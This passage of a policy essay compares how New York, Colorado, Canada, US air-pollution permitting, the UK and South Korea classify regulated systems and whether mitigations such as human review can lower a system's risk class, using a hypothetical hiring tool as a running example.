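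The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker duties to pressure from the technology industry, though the sponsors wanted stronger rules.

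Because New York copied California's definition, a developer covered in one state would usually know that it was covered in the other. Lawmakers could also cite the shared definition in answer to the Trump administration, which had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and complained of "50 discordant" sets of rules. But by copying the definition, New York adopted a revenue figure that California had raised to quiet its own opponents.

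New York kept some power to adjust its law later, because its Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the act. Those rules may supply the detail that Hochul found missing, but companies will have to wait for them to learn exactly what some of their duties require.

### Colorado's high-risk systems

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed on 17 May 2024, covered the kind of use that Newsom criticised SB 1047 for omitting. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision about someone or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Alston & Bird list education, employment, financial services, healthcare, housing and insurance among the areas covered. Model size did not matter, so the hypothetical hiring tool would have been high-risk even if it ran on a laptop.

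Companies that developed or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when a system unlawfully treats people differently because of characteristics such as age or race. Many companies that used these systems also needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments.

Good risk management could help a company in court, but it could not take a system out of the high-risk class. A company accused by the Attorney General of breaking the act had a defence if it had discovered and corrected the violation through its own testing, user feedback or internal review, and was following a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency.

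Suppose an employer finds in its yearly review that its hiring tool rejects too many applicants over 50. It corrects the tool and can show that it follows the federal framework. It may have a defence for the earlier rejections, but the tool remains high-risk and the employer must keep assessing it. An employer that never checked would not have this defence, even if its tool discriminated less.

This was a sensible place to count mitigations. The provider of the hiring tool could only predict how carefully recruiters would work, whereas an employer defending itself has a record of what it did. Officials have to examine that record only in a dispute, so the state doesn't need to assess every product before sale. But following a framework mostly shows that a company has good procedures, and a company can document its risks carefully and still wrongly reject too many people.

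### Two years of delay

Soon after the law passed, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, and other state officials said they wanted to revisit it because they worried about its effects on innovation and competition. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports attempts to amend it over two years and three legislative sessions. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

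In April 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. CFO Dive reports that xAI objected in particular to the duty to take reasonable steps against "algorithmic discrimination", a term it called unconstitutionally vague. Scace (2026) explains in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's Attorney General, Phillip Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer.

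Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces it to a bipartisan legislative committee, set up after growing concern about overregulation. Goodwin also cites the Trump administration's attempts to override state laws and the EU's decision to delay its duties for high-risk systems. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties. Companies, the governor and many of the legislators who would have had to defend the old law had all wanted a change.

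### What became of the high-risk category

Colorado's new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the class of high-risk AI systems with "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law also drops impact assessments and instead requires companies to give people notice, explain unfavourable decisions, let them correct their data and provide meaningful human review.

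The new law keeps part of the category under another name. The old law covered a hiring tool that ranks applicants because hiring is a consequential decision, and the new one will normally cover it for the same reason. The new law is broader in one respect because, as Alston & Bird point out, it has no exception for small businesses that use these systems.

Human involvement can sometimes affect coverage under the phrase "materially influence." If a recruiter reads every application and decides before opening the software's ranking, the employer could argue that the ranking did not influence the decision. That argument would be much weaker if the recruiter saw the ranking first and then reviewed it carefully, because a careful reviewer can still be influenced. As with the EU's exemption, the test concerns the software's role in a decision, so a reviewer's skill at catching errors should make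 little difference.

The new duties help people after a decision has been made. If half of the 400 people wrongly rejected in the hiring example ask for a review, recruiters with the same 75% catch rate will reinstate 150 of them, leaving 250 wrongly rejected. Full review before the decision would leave 100. The number reinstated depends on whether people notice the explanation, understand it and have time to ask for a review, and those who have applied for 60 jobs may not bother.

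On the other hand, Colorado now gives rejected applicants recourse. Kaminski criticised risk regulation for usually offering nothing to the people it fails to protect, and an impact assessment in a company's files would not have given an applicant another chance. Lawmakers could have kept both the duty to assess systems and the duty to offer recourse. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as more targeted, but the law also gives employers less reason to look for discrimination before anyone complains.

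### The number, the category and the duties

The computing threshold was the most stable part of the California and New York laws. It was 10^26 FLOP in the March 2024 draft of SB 1047 and remains so in both enacted laws. The money thresholds changed several times, which supports the critics' claim about political bargaining. A committee admitted that one change was meant to satisfy opponents, and nobody seems to have offered evidence that a company earning $400 million builds safer models than one earning $600 million.

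In California, Newsom and the industry groups wanted to regulate uses or misuse, while supporters of SB 1047 wanted to regulate models. But a year after vetoing that bill, Newsom signed SB 53, which had the same computing threshold, after lawmakers had removed the ban on risky releases and the audits. The bill's duties were therefore probably a larger obstacle than the choice to regulate models. His signature is not conclusive, because the experts' report may have changed his mind about thresholds in the meantime.

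Colorado's law classified systems by use, as Newsom seemed to want, and ran into at least as much trouble as the bill he vetoed. Its replacement still covers consequential decisions, but the main duties are almost completely different.

There is little evidence that leaving mitigations out of the classification caused any of these disputes. The closest anyone came to publicly asking for mitigations to count in classification was the argument over SB 1047's exemption, which the Chamber of Commerce complained nobody could use, but that exemption was for models that lacked dangerous abilities. Companies may have asked privately for their safeguards to count, and a company that could never leave the regulated class had more reason to fight over the duties, but neither point appears in the public arguments of Newsom, NetChoice or xAI.

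Several of the complaints about uncertainty concerned the duties the laws impose, where mitigations do count. xAI argued that the duty to take reasonable steps against discrimination was too vague, and Hochul found New York's duties too unspecific. A company can easily compare its revenue with $500 million, but it is much harder for it to know whether its safeguards are reasonable. If that judgement had also decided whether the law applied, xAI would have had another vague term to challenge.

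## Canada's impact score and American air permits, where mitigations count

Canada's federal government lets a department's mitigations lower the legal class of its AI systems by at most one level. American air pollution law has no such cap. A factory with good enough pollution controls can leave the most strictly regulated class if an authority can make it keep using them.

### How Canada scores a system

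The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs federal bodies that use software to make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit. It does not bind private companies. The Government of Canada launched the directive in March 2019 and amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

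Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, 65 questions about risk produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Another 41 questions produce a mitigation score of up to 77 points, for steps such as consulting people, checking data quality, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. The raw score roughly measures inherent risk, although its questions about data also ask about measures against bias.

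If the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum, it has no effect. At 80% or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The maximum mitigation score is 77, so a department needs at least 62 points to get the deduction. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum impact score, determines the system's level. The duties in this table come from the directive's 2023 text.

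| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

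Departments can also satisfy the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Requirements for notices, explanations and staff training increase with the impact level too. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision.

Suppose a department builds a system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and its raw score is 95. That is 56% of 169, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls by 15% to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. A second system with a raw score of 110 and the same mitigations falls to 93.5, or 55%, and stays in Level III.

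The deduction moves a Level III system down only if its raw score is below about 100, which covers roughly the bottom third of the band. No system can fall two levels, and one with the maximum raw score stays in Level IV at 85% however good its mitigations are. This limits the damage if a department exaggerates its mitigations. The first 61 mitigation points have no effect on a system's level, but the 62nd can lower it and change the department's duties.

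When the benefits system drops to Level II, the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. The department might have earned the deduction by consulting thoroughly and handling personal data carefully, but neither replaces an official who notices that an applicant's medical file is incomplete. A better rule would let a mitigation reduce only the duties that address the same risk.

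### What the points measure

Because Canada's impact score adds up points, low scores on data and design can offset a severe effect. The questions about a system's effects on people are worth at most 52 points, and the question about the type of decision is worth eight. A system with the worst possible answers to all of these, and no other points, would score 60 points, or 36%, which would put it in Level II. Real systems will score points in other areas too, but the data questions alone are worth 55, more than the questions about effects. Gasiola and colleagues say that severity comes first under the EU's AI Act, whereas Canada's score has no such order.

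The official description gives no reason for the 80% condition or the 15% deduction. They may work well enough, but they are policy choices, like the food safety factor that Kaminski criticised. Publishing the weights makes them easier to challenge. The government has also changed the scale. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) gives maximums of 51 points for raw impact and 34 for mitigations, so raw scores from old and new assessments are comparable only as percentages.

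The questionnaire's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department does not know an answer seems to be a mistake. It is cautious for mitigations, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but not knowing about a risk makes the system look safer. If the department with the benefits system could not answer risk questions worth 11 of its 95 points, its score would drop to 84, just under 50%, and the system would be in Level II without any credit for mitigations. The instruction leaves room for what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking.

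Canada has partly solved the problem of timing. A department completes the questionnaire early in the design phase, when most mitigations are only plans, and again before the system goes into use, to confirm that the answers describe what it built. Adopting the measures a level requires can change the level only through a new assessment, but the second assessment counts as one. A department could adopt measures because its system was in Level III, report them the second time, pass 80% on the mitigation questions and move to Level II, where some Level III duties no longer apply. How often this could happen depends on how much the required measures overlap with those questions.

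### Who checks the answers

Departments score their own systems. The World Privacy Forum (2024), an American research group, notes this and compares Canada's approach with tools in Dubai and Ghana. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported an early objection from the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey that the score left room for interpretation. A federal department doesn't sell its system, so it has less to gain from a lenient score than a private company would, but it may still be under pressure to meet a launch date it promised a minister.

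Peer review provides some outside scrutiny. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* asks reviewers whether the department answered accurately, whether its documents support the answers, and whether any errors point to a different level. Peer review would be a good check if it covered every system, but Level I systems don't need it, so a department that wrongly scores its system at 24% also avoids the reviewer who might have noticed the error. The department must still publish the assessment, and a journalist or academic who happened to read it could catch the mistake.

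The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 to a machine-learning system that helps manage Employment Insurance work. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the current score is also 30, which puts the system in Level I. Because that is the lowest level, even perfect mitigations would not have lowered the system's level. The deduction therefore gave the department no reason to improve the system's safeguards, although the department may have had other reasons.

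Supervision has been uneven. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), people consulted about the directive said departments carried out periodic reviews inconsistently. Two years later, in the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, officials proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and that departments send the Secretariat a summary of their compliance. Under the 2023 directive, departments had to review and update their assessments. By May 2026 they also had to approve them, so part of the proposal seems to have been adopted.

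Canada's wider disclosure rules give outsiders little help in judging mitigations that depend on people. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the federal government's first public AI register, which is separate from the impact assessments. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that the entries described technical functions but left out the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require of staff. They studied only the register's text, so these safeguards may exist, but a citizen could not learn from the register whether officials really review a system's recommendations.

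Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the 15% deduction has changed a system's level, or an audit comparing mitigation scores with results. Without either, it is hard to tell whether systems that receive the deduction are safer or just have better-completed forms.

### What a plant could emit

In the United States, a company needs a permit before it starts building a large source of air pollution, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026). In areas that meet national air quality standards, a new plant is a "major" source under the Clean Air Act if it emits, or has the potential to emit, 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons if it is one of 28 listed kinds of plant, such as an oil refinery. A company building a major source must install the best available control technology and analyse the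 plant's effect on the surrounding air. S&P Global reports that a plant below the thresholds can get a "minor source" permit, which is faster to obtain.

A plant's potential to emit is the most it could emit, given its design, if it ran at full capacity all year. Pollution controls and limits on operation reduce that figure only if an authority can enforce them.

Suppose a company wants to install gas engines that emit 100 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour at full power, in a plant with a threshold of 250 tons a year. If the engines ran for all 8,760 hours in a year, they would emit 438 tons, so the plant is a major source. The company expects to run them for only 4,000 hours, which would produce 200 tons, but that expectation doesn't change the classification. If the company accepts a permit condition that caps the engines at 4,000 hours a year and requires a meter, the plant's potential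 to emit drops to 200 tons and it becomes a minor source. If the company instead installs a catalyst that removes 60% of the pollutant, and accepts a condition that the catalyst must always run, the potential drops to about 175 tons.

Lawyers call such a plant a synthetic minor source because it would be a major source without the limits. Regulators assume the plant will pollute as much as it can unless the owner accepts binding limits. In the hiring example, the equivalent would be to assume that recruiters review no rejections unless the employer is legally required to have them reviewed.

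### The rulings that let controls count

In the late 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated a plant's potential emissions as if it had no pollution controls, much as the EU classifies a listed system without counting its mitigations. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this method, holding that a facility's potential emissions depend on its design, including its built-in controls. The judges thought Congress had aimed the heavy duties at plants that could afford them and were responsible for most of the pollution. Under the EPA's method, the heating plant of a large high school could have counted as a major source.

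The Court of Justice reached the opposite result in *People Over Wind*. The two courts were interpreting laws with different purposes, and neither decided whether counting mitigations is a good idea in general.

The EPA's revised rules of 1980 gave credit for controls and operating limits only if they were "federally enforceable", meaning that the EPA itself could act against a breach. Otherwise, an owner could install a filter, get the lighter permit and then switch the filter off to save electricity.

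A legally enforceable limit also had to be verifiable in practice. In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific* (1987), a federal court in Colorado accepted limits on a wood products company's operating hours and production as reductions in its potential emissions. It refused to count a general limit on the tons emitted, because an inspector could hardly verify it. An inspector can check hours and production against records, but a yearly emissions total is often an estimate.

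*National Mining Association v. EPA* (1995) concerned whether controls on hazardous pollutants must be enforceable by the EPA to count. A source of these pollutants is major at 10 tons a year of one pollutant or 25 tons of several combined, and Congress had told the EPA to measure potential emissions "considering controls". The appeals court agreed that the agency could insist on effective controls, but found that it had not justified ignoring effective state and local controls just because it could not enforce them itself. Later that year, in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*, the same court struck down the requirement that controls be federally enforceable in the rules for construction permits.

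Since then the EPA has accepted limits that a state or local authority can enforce, as long as they are enforceable in practice as well as in law. Under its guidance, a limit should be precise, apply over a period short enough for an inspector to detect a breach, and come with monitoring and records that show whether the plant complied. These criteria are easier to apply than a general test of effectiveness, but companies have had to work them out from separate sources. The words "federally enforceable" stayed in the construction rules for decades after the court struck down the requirement.

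### The test in 2026

The potential-to-emit test is still in use. In May 2026 the EPA proposed a new definition of when construction begins. The wording quoted in Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) covers equipment that "emits or has the potential to emit" a regulated pollutant. Under the proposal, a company could build non-emitting parts of a plant before it had a permit, at its own financial risk.

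Another proposal could make it harder for outsiders to check minor-source permits. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), signed on 1 July, proposed removing the federal minimum rules on public participation for these permits. States and local agencies would decide whether to give notice and hold hearings. EPA (2026) says this would reduce administrative burden and speed up permitting. S&P Global later reported that the agency was finalising the rule after thousands of individuals had commented.

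ALL4, an environmental consultancy, points out in *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements* that minor-source programmes include synthetic minor sources, whose permits turn a company's mitigations into legal limits. Neighbours who see a draft permit may know that the plant runs at night, or may ask why nobody has to read the meter. States could keep their own hearings, but in those that do not, only the company and the agency would examine the company's claimed mitigations before construction. In 2021 the EPA's inspector general found that some synthetic minor permits in the natural gas industry did not follow the guidance on enforceable limits, and called for closer oversight.

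Another weakness is that the classification threshold applies to each source separately, while people nearby breathe the combined pollution. Citing the Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes the proposal, CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amazon's minor-source permits in Northern Virginia together allow its data centres' backup generators to emit 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Actual emissions may be far lower if the generators run only in emergencies. Novelli and colleagues' scenario method would count people's combined exposure to multiple sources.

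### Copying Canada's capped credit

Canada's scheme works partly because the department that answers the questions also uses the system, so it knows how many officials it has, what training they received and how people can appeal. The seller of a hiring tool knows none of this about its future customers. An AI law that copied Canada's score would therefore have to apply it to deployers, or give providers credit only for mitigations built into the product.

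If deployers did the scoring, the same hiring tool could be Level II at one employer and Level III at another. That would be a serious problem under the EU's AI Act, which puts most duties on the provider before sale. It would matter less under a law that put the duties on each employer, since each would follow the rules for its own level. But the provider would still have to design a product that customers under the strictest rules could use.

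A private company would also need closer supervision than a government department. Checking every questionnaire would be expensive, but an authority could concentrate on cases where the deduction changes the level, which on Canada's scale happens for about a quarter of the possible raw scores. In those cases, the authority could refuse the deduction until an independent reviewer had confirmed the mitigation score. Other companies could proceed on their raw scores, though the authority would still have to audit some of these because companies could understate them.

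The cap disadvantages careful organisations. If a hospital reduces the errors of a very high-risk system by 99%, a Canadian-style score gives it the same 15% deduction as a hospital with merely good safeguards, and the system may stay in the same class. A legislator might accept this because the evidence for the 99% could be wrong. IEC 62304 allows medical software manufacturers more credit, but only for safeguards outside the software.

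### Copying the enforceable limit

Under the air law's approach, a company would get credit for a mitigation only by making it a condition that an inspector can check and an authority can penalize the company for breaking. An employer might accept a duty to have recruiters review at least 80% of the hiring tool's rejections and to keep a log. If recruiters caught 75% of the wrongful rejections they reviewed, as in the trials, wrongful rejections would fall from 400 in every 10,000 applicants to 160, below the example's threshold of 200.

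The log would prove that the reviews took place but not that they worked. If tired recruiters caught only half of the errors they saw, 240 people would remain wrongly rejected even though the employer had complied with its permit. Engineers can measure an engine's hourly emissions and multiply by the hours it runs, but a recruiter's attention varies, which is the main reason the air rule would be hard to apply to human review. An authority could test the recruiters' attention, for instance by adding known errors to their queue each month and counting how many they caught. This would resemble measuring the gas in a chimney, but employers would have to pay for it and recruiters might learn to spot the tests.

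Technical mitigations fit better. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers could accept a legal duty to serve only vetted customers, and an inspector could check the access records against the list of approved customers. The duty would not work for a developer that has published its model's parameters, because that developer no longer controls who runs the model.

Writing an individual permit for every AI system would take a large staff, and small companies would struggle with the applications. Air regulators reduce this work with general permits and "permits by rule", which, according to ALL4, apply standard criteria and control requirements to categories of similar sources. An AI law could likewise put any provider's hiring software in a lighter class if the software cannot send a rejection until a recruiter has opened the file. Providers would know in advance what to build, and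 an official would check one feature instead of estimating a risk.

### When a mitigation stops working

A mitigation can also disappear after the law has given credit for it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when a department significantly modifies a system. Departments must also review their assessments on a schedule they choose. If a department halves its appeals staff without changing the software, it may not notice that its mitigation score is out of date until the next review.

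Air law is stricter with an owner who asks for a looser limit. If the owner of the plant with the gas engines asks to run it for 6,000 hours, its potential to emit rises to 300 tons, and the authority must treat it as a major source whose construction has not yet begun. The owner must then meet the requirements it originally avoided, at a stage when changing the equipment may be more expensive. An AI law could copy this rule almost word for word, so that a provider that removed a safeguard would have to meet the full duties as if the product were new.

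The rules for hazardous pollutants show what can happen without such strictness. Under the EPA's 1995 "once in, always in" policy, a plant that was major when a standard took effect remained subject to it even if its emissions later fell below the threshold. The agency withdrew the policy in 2018 and adopted a rule in 2020 that lets a plant become a minor source at any time. Suppose a standard forces a plant to cut its emissions of one pollutant from 30 tons to one. If the plant then accepts an enforceable limit of nine tons, it can leave the major class, and its emissions can legally rise to that limit unless another rule prevents it. But the old policy gave a plant emitting 11 tons less reason to cut its emissions to nine, because it would have stayed in the major class anyway.

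Safeguards on AI models can also fail while the developer does everything its permit requires, because users may find a way past a model's filter. A pollution filter wears out, but nobody is trying to defeat it. A permit for an AI model would therefore need to specify how well the filter must perform against current attacks, and to require frequent tests by people trying to defeat it.

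## The United Kingdom and South Korea, where regulators judge the case

The UK has no law that sorts AI systems into risk classes. Existing regulators apply laws such as those on discrimination and data protection to a company's use of AI, and they can take its mitigations into account. South Korea has a list of sensitive areas, somewhat like the EU's, but a company unsure whether the law covers its system can ask a government ministry.

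### Why Britain fixed no risk levels

In March 2023, the UK government set out its planned policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It declined to "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies" and wanted regulators to consider the outcomes AI is likely to produce in a particular application. Mitigations count under this approach because they change those outcomes, but the government left each regulator to decide how much weight to give them.

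One of the government's reasons was that broad categories include harmless systems. It gave the example of software that spots superficial scratches on machinery, which is fairly low-risk even in critical infrastructure. It also thought that a chatbot handling requests for an online clothes shop should face different rules from a similar one used in medical diagnosis. These examples have limited force against the EU's list, because it covers only the safety components of critical infrastructure, and a law that classifies systems by use can easily distinguish a shop's chatbot from a diagnostic one.

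The government's argument about missed opportunities is better. Regulators had told it that a risk assessment should include what is lost by not using AI. Suppose a screening tool misses five cancers in every 10,000 patients, while doctors working without it miss eight. Assessors who looked only at the tool would count five patients harmed. If they compared it with doctors working without it, they would find three fewer patients harmed, but a list of uses doesn't include that comparison.

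Ministers also worried that rigid definitions would soon date and that new legal duties could hold back innovation. They thought existing regulators knew their sectors best and that a new AI regulator would cause "complexity and confusion", so they gave the existing regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to contest a decision. The principles were not legally binding, but the government expected to oblige regulators to have regard to them later, unless the voluntary arrangement worked well enough.

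General-purpose models are difficult to regulate under this approach. The UK government acknowledged this in 2024 after consulting on its white paper, according to Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*. A flaw in one model could cause harm across the whole economy, beyond the remit of any single regulator, and it was not always clear how existing rules would apply. The government's AI Security Institute now tests such models, but developers cooperate voluntarily.

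### Which regulators would judge the hiring tool

The invented hiring tool would interest at least two British regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act 2010. A rejected applicant could also bring a discrimination claim against the employer in an employment tribunal. The UK does not sort AI systems into risk classes, so the seller would not have to classify the tool before putting it on the market.

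Human review can still affect which rules apply. UK data protection law adds safeguards for significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. If recruiters review only 10% of rejections, the other 90% need those safeguards. For the reviewed cases, the ICO would have to check whether the recruiter really reconsidered the application. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, wants these safeguards strengthened. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee warned that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the software's output.

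The same mitigation could satisfy the ICO but not the EHRC. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants are women, and women make up 300 of the 400 people the tool wrongly rejects. If recruiters review every rejection and catch 75% of the errors for both sexes, 75 women and 25 men remain wrongly rejected. The review has prevented most of the harm and may well count as meaningful human involvement. But women are still three times as likely as men to be wrongly rejected, so equality law might require the employer to justify using the tool.

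Both regulators can look at what a particular employer does. If recruiters check only 10% of cases, they would find 370 wrongful rejections rather than the 100 promised in the seller's brochure. Regulators do not have to predict a customer's behaviour before the sale, but they often judge the tool after it has rejected people. This approach also puts most of the responsibility on an employer that did not build the software and may be unable to inspect it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee objected that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

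In late 2026 four British regulators responded at about the same time to Meta's launch of an AI agent called Muse in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority reminded businesses that consumer law applies fully to AI. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the authority also said Meta had changed Muse's terms to make them fairer. The ICO, the financial regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom, issued statements too. Britain got the terms changed without an AI law, but a smaller company planning a similar product now has four regulators' statements to read.

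### Gaps, overlaps and the cost to firms

The UK government's 2023 white paper illustrates the uncertainty with an imaginary insurer, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, that wants to set premiums with an algorithm. The insurer may have to follow data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law, and the government admitted that working out which rules apply "can be challenging". Businesses had also told ministers that regulators sometimes made conflicting demands, while some risks fell between their remits. They warned that the cost of complying with complicated rules could drive a disproportionate number of small firms out of the market.

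Regulators were more confident about their own abilities, at least at first. In 2024 they told a House of Commons committee that they were "well-placed to respond", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. But the law firm Wiggin quotes the committee as calling the money offered to regulators for AI "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge". The committee suggested that the next government consider charging the industry a levy.

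By February 2026 at least 13 British regulators had responsibilities that touched on AI. Three of them, the ICO, the EHRC and Ofcom, gave evidence to the Joint Committee that month. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* describes calls for more money and closer cooperation, and a warning that new legal powers alone would not be enough. A regulator that judges systems individually needs more staff than one that applies a list, which a few lawyers can do. To weigh an employer's mitigations, it needs people who can test the software and watch the recruiters.

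The ICO did not think Britain needed a new law to protect privacy. It told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The ICO may be right about its own field, where it has one main body of law to enforce, but its view is weaker evidence about harms that no regulator is responsible for.

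Part of the uncertainty comes from having many regulators, which is separate from whether they judge case by case. A single AI regulator could weigh each system's mitigations individually, while 13 regulators could all use the same closed list. Even if a single regulator replaced them, an employer would not know how much human review is enough until someone wrote down a standard.

### Parliament's call for risk levels

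On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee published its report, after an inquiry of more than a year. It called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates it. It asked for a dedicated AI bill and one independent regulator for all sectors. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill would sort systems by risk and place heavier duties on the riskier ones. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and every company in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence. Parliament would write broad principles into the law and leave the details to codes of practice, which are quicker to update.

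This would bring Britain closer to the EU, and the committee suggested the AI Act as a starting point for some of the duties. But a "high risk of causing harm" could mean inherent or residual risk, so the bill's drafters would have to choose. If mitigations counted, a company might avoid prior approval by promising that recruiters would check the tool's work. The committee's doubts about token human reviewers are a good reason not to allow that. It would be safer for the regulator to examine the mitigations when it decides whether to approve the tool.

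Opponents of a single regulator doubt that it could know enough about every sector. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that it might adopt a one-size-fits-all approach and lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare and legal services. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Harper, a Conservative peer who had served in the government that wrote the white paper, also wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties to support growth and innovation. A new regulator could hire specialists, but it would have to compete for them with the regulators that already employ them.

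In November a second committee, the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for legislation, this time on safety and security. It listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, the first being that unacceptable harms and risk thresholds are not defined. It found that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute to supply the evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the result. This would be an acceptance threshold set by elected politicians, which neither the EU code of practice nor California's law provides.

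### The government's position

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced any more than two years later. Its reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November 2026, and Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the date had passed without one. When the government did reply, it committed to neither an AI bill nor a statutory regulator, and said it would keep the current framework under review.

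The British government has shown more concern about the most advanced models. At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his plans for a Cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement on keeping humans in control. One of his four proposed guardrails would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations, so his plans do not change which British rules apply to a hiring tool.

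Ministers are also still making rules sector by sector. In October they accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The commission favours continuing to check products after they go on sale, because medical AI changes with updates and performs differently depending on the staff, data and working methods around it. This is a sensible way to treat mitigations that depend on people, since a regulator can see whether they still work. But it will apply only to healthcare, so it won't cover an employer using the hiring tool.

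### South Korea's high-impact systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main regulated class is "high-impact" AI, which means systems that a company uses in a listed area and that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the official guideline covers energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear power, criminal investigation, recruitment, loan screening, transport, public services, and primary and secondary education.

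Companies that provide high-impact AI must explain its results, prepare a plan to protect users, keep records and arrange for human oversight. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that they must try to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before building it into a product. The law also places separate safety duties on "high-performance" models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly the computing threshold in California and New York.

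A company first decides for itself whether its system is high-impact. The guideline gives separate criteria and example cases for each sector. According to the Korean law firm BKL, a company that finds this difficult can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether the system is high-impact under Article 33. The ministry can consult a committee of experts. An EU provider claiming the exemption under Article 6(3) also starts with a self-assessment, but has no equivalent way to get an official decision before selling its product.

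IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* links the right to ask to uncertainty about which systems qualify. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that before the law took effect, its text had been available for more than a year but gave little detail on the scope of the duties or who had to follow them. A presidential decree and official guidelines supplied the details. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* dates the guidance for businesses on high-impact AI to 22 January, the day the duties began.

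### Whether human review can change the Korean class

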